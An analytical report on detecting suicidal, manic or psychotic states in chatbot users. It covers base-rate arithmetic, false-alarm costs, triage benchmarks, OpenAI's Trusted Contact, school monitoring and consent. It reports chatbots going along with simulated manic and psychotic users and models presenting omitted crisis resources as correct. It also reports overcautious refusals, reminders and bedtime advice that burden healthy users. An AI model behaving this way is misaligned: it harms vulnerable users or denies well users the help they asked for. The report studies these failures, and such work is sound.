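Many healthy people have habits that resemble signs of mania or sleep deprivation. A nurse on night shifts may write at 4 a.m. and sleep soundly from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. The long daytime gap in the messages would show this, but a rule based only on late-night use would flag the nurse every week. Time zones cause a cruder mistake. If an app uses London time, messages that a user in Sydney sends in the afternoon will appear to have been sent in the small hours.

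Flagging sleep deprivation in new parents would usually be correct, but they would already know about it. The baby may not explain everything, though, because the risk of mania and psychosis is higher in the weeks after childbirth, especially for women with bipolar disorder. A new mother who has hardly slept and feels better than ever needs more attention than one who is exhausted.

Caffeine can hide sleep loss from a system that relies on typing. Althoff and colleagues measured slowing in people who could drink as much coffee as they wanted, so their results already include any effect of caffeine. Fang and colleagues didn't record caffeine at all. Large amounts of caffeine can also make someone restless, talkative and unable to sleep, which looks more like mania.

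Deadlines and good news are the hardest cases, because they change behaviour in the same direction as mania does. Someone whose start-up has just found an investor may sleep four hours, send far more messages than usual and make grand plans. Comparing them with their own baseline doesn't help, because their behaviour really is unusual. The content of the messages doesn't always settle the question either. For example, someone may draft a resignation letter at 4 a.m. whether or not they are manic.

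Duration is more informative, because excitement usually fades within days and gives way to tiredness, while a manic episode typically lasts a week or more. A chatbot that can't wait that long could ask whether the person feels tired, how many nights this has gone on, and whether anyone close to them has commented on a change. The last question is useful even if the person insists they are fine, because friends often notice hypomania first.

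## Why most flags for a rare state can be wrong

Almost no one who writes to a chatbot on a given day is suicidal, psychotic or manic. A system that wrongly flags a small share of the rest can produce more false flags than true ones, even if it catches nearly everyone in danger.

### Bayes' rule with low base rates

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value (PPV) for any base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

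The numerator is the share of all users whom the system flags correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it flags by mistake. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table uses these estimates as illustrative base rates, assumes a sensitivity of 90%, and shows the expected results for a million users.

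| Base rate | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 0.07% | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.07% | 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |

When a state is rare, specificity affects PPV far more than sensitivity does. If the system in the top row caught every suicidal user instead of 90% of them, its PPV would rise only from 12% to 13%. For half of its flags to be right, it would need a specificity of about 99.86%, or 99.94% for psychosis and mania.

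Even when 88% of flags are wrong, a flag raises the probability that a user is in danger from 0.15% to 12%, about eightyfold. Whether 12% is enough to act on depends on the consequences of acting when the user is not in danger.

In the audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, six of the 600 random conversations were true cases, a base rate of 1%. The judge that Stamatis and colleagues used flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its specificity was 99.2%, but only 55% of its flags were right. The researchers had deliberately favoured catching cases over avoiding false alarms because clinicians were to review the flags.

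If the same judge worked on a population with a base rate of 0.15%, about 15% of its flags would be correct. That figure is uncertain because the specificity estimate rests on only five false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 98.1% to 99.7%, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, 8% of flagged messages would be flagged correctly, compared with 39% of flagged weekly users.

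### Checking every message

Repeated checks give a system more chances to be wrong about the same person. If a user who is well sends n messages, and the errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − specificityⁿ

With 200 messages and a specificity of 99.9%, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At 99% it is 87%.

Suppose that every user sends 200 messages a week and the company marks an account as soon as the system flags one message. A specificity of 99.9% for messages then becomes 82% for accounts. Even if the system caught all of the 0.15% of users in danger, fewer than one in a hundred marked accounts would belong to them. To keep a specificity of 99.9% for accounts, the system could raise only about one false alarm in 200,000 messages.

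Real errors are not independent. A horror writer may set off flags repeatedly, while someone who only asks about spreadsheets may never set off any. Fewer than 18% of healthy users would then receive a false flag, but some would receive many.

A company could wait for two flags before it marks an account. If errors are independent, this would cut the 18% to under 2%, but the system would miss people who mention suicide only once. Waiting also helps less when errors are correlated, since the horror writer will soon trigger a second false flag. Judging the whole conversation once avoids repeated chances for error and gives the system more context, but someone has to decide when the conversation is long enough to judge.

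### What OpenAI's percentages measure

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts OpenAI's percentages into about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the roughly 800 million weekly users these numbers imply, a system with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 800,000 people a week. Having people review so many flags would be a very large job, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI's few reviewers already have more disturbing messages than they can get through.

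The 1.2 million is OpenAI's estimate of how many users had conversations containing certain indicators, not a count of suicidal users. It leaves out people who were suicidal but didn't mention it, and may include people whose messages only looked suicidal. OpenAI published neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detection, and did not say whether it had adjusted the percentages for errors. It said the percentages came from an initial analysis and might change materially as its definitions and methods developed. Some users fall into more than one category, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

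Changing the definition alone can greatly change such estimates. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% involved real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, but 23 times as many, 4.90%, touched on mental health in any way. They recommend reporting crises separately from clinical questions and from general emotional talk. OpenAI's figures also rest on different definitions. Its estimate of 0.15% of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while its estimate of 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

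### Correcting a flagged rate

If a system's error rates are known, a formula from 1978 called the Rogan–Gladen estimator can turn the share of people it flags into an estimate of the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that act as judges. The flagged rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

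Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The system in the top row of the table flags 11,335 people in a million, or 1.1335%. The formula gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%, which matches the true rate assumed in the table. Someone who treated the flagged rate as the true rate would overestimate how common the state is by a factor of more than seven.

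Suppose that 0.15% is the raw share of users that OpenAI's system flagged. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the true rate would be 0.056%, and only a third of the flags would be right. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 99.99%, the true rate would be 0.16%. If the sensitivity were then only 20%, the true rate would be 0.70%. OpenAI's number is compatible with all three true rates.

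The formula also rules out some specificities. A specificity of 99.8% would give a negative true rate, because the system would wrongly flag 0.2% of healthy users, more than the 0.15% of all users it flagged in total. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls a negative rate meaningless, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. So if OpenAI's percentage is the raw share of users flagged, its system has a specificity of at least about 99.85%, and the 99% rows in the table describe a worse system than the one OpenAI used.

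McBain and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% on 370 conversations that people had labelled. Correcting the broader count of 4.90% with those figures gives a true rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. The figures also imply that the classifier flagged about 13% of the labelled sample but under 5% of the full collection. The labels may have used a looser definition than the count did, or the sample may have been unusually rich in mental health conversations. Either way, the formula assumes that error rates measured on the labelled sample also hold for the full collection, and here they did not.

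Low sensitivity also makes it hard to estimate how common a state is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of customer-service agents' faults. If such a judge flagged faults in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, and if it flagged none, no correction could recover the true rate. Similarly, a chatbot company that sees almost no flags for mania may have few manic users, or a system that can't recognise them.

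Estimating specificity for rare states takes a lot of reviewing. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 users without the state is wrongly flagged, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 such users and find none who were flagged.

### Is 0.07% too low to be true?

Critics object that psychosis and mania are at least ten times as common in the general population as in OpenAI's estimate. Roughly 5% of adults have suicidal thoughts in a given year, so OpenAI's figure of 0.15% also looks low. On this view, OpenAI's detection misses most cases, or people in these states seldom reveal them to ChatGPT. People in these states might also use ChatGPT less than others do, but that seems less likely.

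The comparison is weaker than it looks, because population surveys usually count people who had a condition at any time in a year or a lifetime, whereas OpenAI counted signs that appeared within one week. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 3% of users have an illness that can cause psychosis or mania, that they are acutely unwell one week in ten, and that a quarter of those who are unwell show it in what they type. The weekly figure would then be 0.075%, even with perfect detection. Similarly, the 0.15% covers explicit signs of planning or intent, and most people who have suicidal thoughts in a given year are not planning suicide in a given week.

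If only a quarter of acutely ill users show signs of their illness, the 0.07% figure leaves out the other three quarters. The objection is right that 0.07% is a poor estimate of how many users are psychotic or manic, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI's detection is bad.

### Fifteen chatbots judging urgency

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* tested whether chatbots could judge how soon someone needs care. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 vignettes, and a psychiatrist checked them. The vignettes fell into four equal groups: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each vignette into a message from the patient or someone close to them, including every relevant fact.

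The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), in each case by recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In 763 of their 786 errors (97.1%), they recommended care that was too urgent. They chose the right level for only 19.6% of the cases that needed assessment within a week, which is worse than guessing at random among the four levels. They sent nearly half of the 24-to-48-hour cases to emergency care. These counts imply that, in a test where one case in four was an emergency, at least a third of their emergency recommendations were wrong by the study's labels.

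The share of false flags would rise if emergencies were rarer, but the test can't show by how much in ordinary use, because even its routine cases were people with psychiatric problems. They are harder to distinguish from people in an emergency than someone asking for a recipe is.

In the misses, the chatbots often noticed that a person was deteriorating badly but chose a lower level because the person was not suicidal or violent. Seven of the 15 chatbots under-triaged someone with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days, was badly short of sleep and could not stay safe alone. Two under-triaged a psychotic, manic architect who was selling off assets. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 misses, as they did in almost every other answer, so their stated confidence would not have helped anyone find the mistakes.

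Much of the error came from where each chatbot placed the boundaries between urgency levels. The chatbots ranked the cases in similar orders, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more. The researchers made a relabelling rule for each chatbot, such as treating some of its higher levels as one level lower, and then applied the rules to reworded messages. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies. This result is promising, but the reworded messages described the same 112 cases, so the rules might work less well on new ones.

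Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed 63.1% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a clinician and a chatbot, so some of what the study counts as chatbot error is ordinary disagreement. The chatbots' miss rate rose to 8.1% on the emergencies that at least 75% of clinicians recognised. The clinicians are a weak standard, though, because the records list only one as a psychiatrist and give no clear specialty for 38. Microsoft, which sells a chatbot for health questions, paid for the ratings and employs two of the researchers.

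### Making a model check its own answer

Having a model check its first answers can remove false positives. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on diagnosing 106 teaching cases. Each model was then shown its own diagnoses two at a time and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other better. It dropped any diagnosis it judged unnecessary.

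PPV rose for every model, for example from 53% to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 76% to 78% for o3-pro. The check could only remove diagnoses, so it could not raise sensitivity, which fell slightly in all four models, though not significantly. Across the four, the check removed 117 wrong diagnoses and 23 right ones, which is a net improvement if the two kinds of error matter equally.

The trade-off was clearer in an earlier study by the same group, described by Dolan (2026) in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*. Leading older GPT models through psychiatrists' decision trees raised PPV from about 40% to 65%, while sensitivity fell from about 77% to 71%.

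These results may not carry over to chatbots. All but one of the 106 cases had a disorder, and every model gave the exception a diagnosis too. The check would not have helped, because it stops when one diagnosis is left and so can never find that a person is well. A system whose users are mostly well needs to be able to reach that finding most of all. Sarma and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold where illness is rare.

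A company could instead require two systems to agree before it flags anyone. If each had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag one healthy user in 10,000. At a base rate of 0.15%, PPV would rise from 12% to 92%, but sensitivity would fall to 81%.

Requiring two detectors to agree helps less in practice than it would if their errors were independent. Systems that read the same text tend to make some of the same mistakes, and a convincing suicide note in a novel could fool both. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for risky behaviour by chatbots, such as claiming to have emotions, rather than for users' mental states. A simple classifier had a precision of 0.76 and a language model judge 0.80. Requiring both to agree raised precision to 0.86, with recall of 0.76.

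## What a flag sets off, and what each error costs

The harm of a false alarm or a missed case depends on what the flag sets off. A flag that is right 12% of the time may be good enough for showing someone a helpline number, but it is far too weak for sending the police to their home. Missing someone matters less if the response would not have helped them.

### From a change of tone to a police visit

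The mildest response is a change in how the chatbot writes, which users may not notice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT tries to de-escalate conversations in which it detects distress, and may suggest a break after long use. Anthropic has added reminders to long conversations that instruct Claude to praise less and to avoid reinforcing beliefs that might be symptoms of mania or psychosis.

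Users can see a helpline banner but easily ignore it and continue the conversation. Claude.ai shows one when its classifier finds a relevant conversation, and ChatGPT displays local crisis lines. Rerouting is more disruptive because it switches the user to a different model, perhaps in the middle of a thought. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

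ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and shows crisis resources instead. It can do this without judging the user's mental state, because the instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them. A model that refuses to continue a personal conversation because the user seems unstable is relying on such a judgment, and if the judgment is wrong, a person who is well loses the conversation they wanted.

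Human review reduces the user's privacy somewhat, even if the reviewer decides nothing is wrong. Telling someone the user knows is more intrusive. OpenAI can alert a contact an adult user has chosen, or the parents of a teenager with a linked account. A chatbot for schools called Alongside notifies school staff.

Police involvement is the most intrusive response. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, though it might report threats to other people. But some crisis hotlines call the police when they judge the danger to be imminent, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, so giving a user a hotline number can still lead to a police visit.

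### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults, in May 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do.
2. An automated system looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
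3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, in under an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
4. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. It mentions self-harm as the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

This design makes false alarms less harmful because the user has agreed in advance and chosen who will be contacted, the reviewers can discard mistakes, and the message reveals little. The user can remove the contact at any time, though OpenAI does not say whether doing so after the warning would stop the message. If it would, a user who is well could prevent a mistaken alert, but a user in danger could also keep their contact from finding out. The feature covers only self-harm, so a manic user who planned to drive through the night would not set it off.

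A feature that users must switch on can help only those who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found in September that ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about Trusted Contact. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT suggested that the question might be about another app, and the reporter had to correct it before it confirmed that the feature existed. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported good adoption but gave no numbers. If one user in 20 had signed up, and people at risk were as likely to sign up as anyone else, even perfect detection would lead to a message for only one in 20 people at risk.

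Suicide prevention experts told NPR that the feature could help some people. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would prefer ChatGPT to offer it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. People in her organisation's focus groups, who had experienced suicidal thoughts, wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who had never told anyone, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden.

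### A death after a helpline referral

Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old woman who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, died in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, which had been acting as a therapist called Harry.

ChatGPT did recommend 988, the US crisis line, so it had detected some sign of danger. Chatterjee reports that it is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted the line, and nobody who could have gone to see her learned that she was at risk. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. That may be right, though she might have told no one without it either. A single death can't establish which response would have prevented it, but this one does show that a person can remain just as isolated after a chatbot correctly flags the risk and gives them a phone number.

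### How often chatbots fail to refer people

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The results of DistressBench, the research behind the article, are less alarming than that summary.

They imply that only about 2% of the crises that models fully recognised ended without any route to human help, or about 6% if only the last reply counts. Incomplete referrals were more common. The best model missed a resource step in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the worst in 69.6%.

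Models were weaker at calming the situation. The median model met 46.0% of the de-escalation criteria, compared with 74.6% for the best. Average scores rose only slightly as the danger grew, from 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm to 71.9% when they were acting on a plan.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether models left things out because they could not recognize a better reply. They showed each of 22 models its own reply beside one that met a criterion its reply had failed. When given the criterion, the models could usually pick out the better reply, but without it they mostly chose their own. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations presented the omission as correct. The experiment could not determine whether the models were wrong or the clinicians' checklists required more than a distressed person needs. Some of the failures the benchmark counts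 may therefore be disagreements about how much to intervene.

Misses are probably more common when people only hint at trouble. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. They did worse on eating disorders, where users might present symptoms as dieting or discipline.

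### When chatbots go along with psychosis and mania

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured what chatbots do when they fail to adjust to a vulnerable user. In its framework, SIM-VAIL, a language model plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting profiles talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

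The simulated users in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* pushed the chatbots hard. One set of instructions in the paper's *Nature Medicine* supplement has a manic user dismiss friends' worries as overreactions and invite the chatbot to agree that the user is just driven. Scores were highest and rose fastest in conversations involving psychosis and mania. Simulated healthy users with the same six aims drew significantly less concerning replies, so a general tendency to agree with users does not fully explain the problem.

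The chatbots' scores differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.0, followed by GPT-5 at 3.0, and Grok 4 scored worst. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9 when GPT-5 replaced the Claude models as simulated user and judge. All nine models are now old, and the researchers tested them without the banners and classifiers that companies add to their apps. Clinicians agreed only weakly on what was concerning. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41, and a clinician's and the automated judge's at 0.49.

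As in other tests of replies, a bad score does not show whether the chatbot had recognised the user's state. But one experiment tested a remedy by replacing the first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer version and letting the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning, and a difference of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale lasted for the five turns the researchers followed. The effect is small, but changing tone early also takes little effort. The experiment altered only replies that were already bad, so it does not show how such caution would affect users who are well.

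### How refusals feel

Some evidence of that harm comes from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals and interviewed 16 of them. One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this "infantilizing" and began to wonder what the company would do with what he had told the chatbot. Another user was discussing ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said that it could not break curses.

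Others described shame or the loss of a friend. One woman preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because she could tell that she had set something off. A professional worried that a depressed person would conclude that even the AI did not want to help. Another thought that giving someone only a crisis number could feel like hanging up on them, though the professionals generally still favoured referring people to human care.

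The survey results were milder than these stories. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to neutral. The two groups together expected the long-term effects to be better (4.07) than the short-term ones (3.49). One man who was angry at first later decided ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital.

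Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had experienced a refusal while seeking support. Participants also rated scenarios taken from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly share bad experiences. The study is therefore good evidence of how refusals can hurt, but not of how often they do. Some of the refusals, like the one about alcohol, probably came from rules about medical advice rather than any judgment about the user's mind.

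### Claude's long conversation reminder

A change of tone can also upset people. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains about a reminder that Anthropic added to long conversations with Claude. It told Claude to skip flattery, examine users' theories critically and, if a user showed signs of mania, psychosis or dissociation, avoid reinforcing their beliefs. Users could read the reminder in the log of Claude's reasoning. Fitzgerald describes people who felt watched and began to doubt their own sanity, and quotes one who said that every long conversation turned into an argument about the reminders.

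The article is an opinion piece based on anecdotes, but the concern is reasonable. If length alone triggers the reminder, nearly everyone who receives it will be well, including novelists and programmers working on long projects. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a post on a users' blog, claims that a classifier can also trigger the reminders and that they returned in 2026.

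Repeating the instruction helped models recognise suicidal statements late in the therapy transcripts that Kalinich and colleagues used. A reminder about psychosis might also help, but their study did not test that.

Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to hide such mechanisms. This would spare users from seeing the reminder, but healthy users would still get colder replies and would no longer know why. The woman who preferred blunt refusals objected to this kind of concealment.

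Some false alarms are merely annoying. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reports that Claude tells users to go to bed, advice most people can easily ignore.

### False alarms in school monitoring

Schools provide some of the little public data on what happens after an alert. Many American schools use software such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools monitored students online.

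Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, describes an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, and over 200 came from homework. One student believed Gaggle had flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health". The alerts also covered matters such as nudity and violence, so the positive predictive value for suicide risk alone could be higher or lower than one third.

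In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary examinations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation. That is about one examination for every seven alerts. We can't tell from these figures how many of the 72 students were in danger, because an examination shows only that someone acted on the alert.

A correct alert can also do harm. An investigation carried by Newsday found at least six students in Vancouver, Washington, whose writing about their sexuality or gender may have been exposed to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an alert about self-harm led to a student being outed to their family.

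Evidence of the benefits is weaker than the companies' claims. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) counts 26,855 emergency phone calls, 455,348 lesser alerts and 1,088 lives saved in one school year. By that count, there were about 25 emergency calls for every life saved. Education Week (2021) reported that the company had calculated an earlier total by counting reports from school districts, or flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. Many people who write down a plan do not die by suicide, so this method exaggerates the number of lives saved. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites the Associated Press's finding that no independent research had confirmed such claims.

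The most favourable study is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compared 65 counties where schools used Beacon with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic but 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties in 2021 and 2022. The researchers acknowledge they can't firmly attribute the difference to the software. For example, schools that bought it may also have hired more counsellors.

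### Police visits and people who stop confiding

Police visits can be dangerous, especially for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed avoided 988 because it had once checked her location and she worried that the police would turn up. Lurye quotes Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, as saying that a very high number of children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

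A psychologist in the refusal study said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and decides to tell her nothing in future, in case she calls the police again. She can try to rebuild trust over later sessions, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

These are individual accounts, and none of these works measures how many people stop confiding. Anyone who hears that a chatbot might call the police has a reason not to tell it about suicidal thoughts. If many people withhold them, the system will miss more of the users it is meant to identify, and the harm will extend beyond those the police visit.

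### The probability at which acting is worth it

A simple rule connects these costs to the probability that a flag is right. Let p be that probability. If the company acts, it risks harming someone who is well, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the harm of a false alarm. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the harm of a missed case. Acting is better when the second cost is larger than the first, which means when:

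p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

C_FN must be the harm that the action would have averted, minus any harm it does to the person in danger, rather than the whole harm of the crisis. If nobody ever called a helpline after seeing a banner, C_FN for a banner would be zero and showing one would never be worthwhile, however severe the crisis.

The table uses invented numbers. One unit is the annoyance of an unnecessary banner, and an average crisis does 50,000 units of harm if nobody intervenes.

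| Response | C_FP | Share of the crisis's harm averted | C_FN | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 1% | 500 | 0.2% |
| Rerouting to a more careful model | 20 | 2% | 1,000 | 2% |
| Message to a chosen contact | 300 | 10% | 5,000 | 6% |
| Police visit | 10,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 50% |

With these numbers, a flag with a 12% chance of being right would justify a message to a chosen contact but not a police visit. At 1%, only the banner would be worthwhile.

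The banner's threshold does not depend much on the exact figures, since it stays below 1% as long as the banner averts more than 99 times as much harm in a true case as it causes in a false one. The police threshold is more sensitive. Assuming the average crisis is ten times as bad would lower it to about 9%, and the banner's to 0.02%. But most people with suicidal thoughts would survive without intervention, so the average harm of a missed case is much smaller than the harm of a death. A police visit also frightens or injures some of the people it is meant to save, which lowers C_FN further.

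A false alarm may do less harm than it seems to when the response is mild. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, argue from Norwegian data that adolescents whom a model wrongly classifies as having attempted suicide may be at higher risk of doing so later. A helpline number might still be useful to them, but a raised future risk would not justify an immediate police visit.

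A chatbot can also check with the user before anyone takes drastic action. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a chatbot that, when it detects possible risk, tells the student it is concerned and asks whether it is right. If the student says yes and confirms a severe issue, they answer questions about its severity, get a hotline number and make a safety plan, while an automated message alerts school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours.

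Suppose a flag has a 12% chance of being right, 60% of people in danger would say yes when asked, and 2% of the others would say yes by mistake or as a joke. A yes would raise the probability of danger to about 80%, but a no would lower it only to about 5%, so it makes sense for a clinician to check denials. However, 24 hours is a long time to wait if the student was lying.

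## Consent, privacy law and laws that require detection

Alongside's chatbot shows a student what it has inferred and prompts the student to say whether it is right. Users can't respond this way to a classifier that scans their messages in the background, so any consent has to come from something they did earlier, such as opening an account or typing the message.

### What a user agrees to by typing

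A user who asks a chatbot for a reply consents to some assessment of their mental state, but only as much as the reply needs. A chatbot can't sensibly answer "I haven't slept for two nights and I feel amazing" without considering whether the writer is well. If the same person asks for a bread recipe, scoring the message for suicide risk doesn't help answer it, so the request doesn't justify the scoring, though there may be other good reasons to do it.

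Storing the assessment needs further justification because a flag on an account can outlast the crisis, leak in a data breach, or reach a court in a custody dispute. Sharing the assessment gives it to someone who can act on it, so who receives it matters a great deal. A user might be glad for their sister to hear that they seem manic but horrified if their employer did.

Most people accept terms of service without reading them, and they can't refuse one clause and keep the rest. That hardly matters for the reply, because the user asked for it. For the assessment of the user's mental state, the terms can at least give notice, so that someone who dislikes scanning can use another service. A clause about using data "for safety" is a poor basis for storage or sharing, because users can't tell from it who might learn what about them. Anthropic discloses in its protocol that automated systems look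 for suicidal thoughts, but not how long it keeps a flag or who can see it.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) notes that HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, does not cover most companies that predict suicide, so it does not stop them from sharing predictions without the person's knowledge.

### Consent during a crisis and before one

A company could ask for consent when a user's messages set off a flag. Being suicidal does not in itself remove a person's capacity to answer. Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, so someone may be able to decide whether to see a helpline number but be too distressed to weigh the consequences of their mother finding out. A manic user may agree to anything, and a user who believes that strangers are watching them may take the question as proof. The chatbot would have to judge capacity from those same few messages,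 and could disregard a valid refusal.

Asking only the users who seem to be in crisis also cannot authorise the assessment, because the system has to assess users before it can choose whom to ask.

People can avoid both problems by deciding while they are well, as users of Trusted Contact do. But OpenAI lets them remove the contact at any time, so their earlier decision doesn't bind them. Psychiatry has a stricter version called a Ulysses contract, in which a person with a recurring illness authorises treatment in advance and asks others to ignore any later refusal.

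Suppose that Maya, who has bipolar disorder, tells a chatbot in March to alert her sister if she seems manic, and not to let her cancel the arrangement. She remembers how her last episode ended and spent a year paying off the debts. In June the chatbot flags her, but she says she feels fine and wants the arrangement to end. She has to live with the alert, and she may be right that she is well. If she is, the chatbot would be following an old instruction against the wishes of a competent adult.

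One answer is that the instruction should apply only when Maya lacks capacity. This settles who has authority in principle, but a chatbot is badly placed to judge whether she lacks capacity. Another answer is to ask her after she recovers whether she is glad her sister was told. Her approval would be good evidence, but she would not be a neutral judge, since she would no longer be in the state of mind in which she objected.

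A waiting period for cancelling, such as 48 hours, might be a reasonable compromise, since a user who was well would usually lose little. However, someone whose trusted contact is a partner who has become abusive needs to remove them at once, and a manic user could use any exception that allowed this.

### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter add-on. It scanned the tweets of accounts that a subscriber followed, without the account holders' consent. When it found certain words or phrases, it emailed the subscriber links to the tweet and to advice on offering support.

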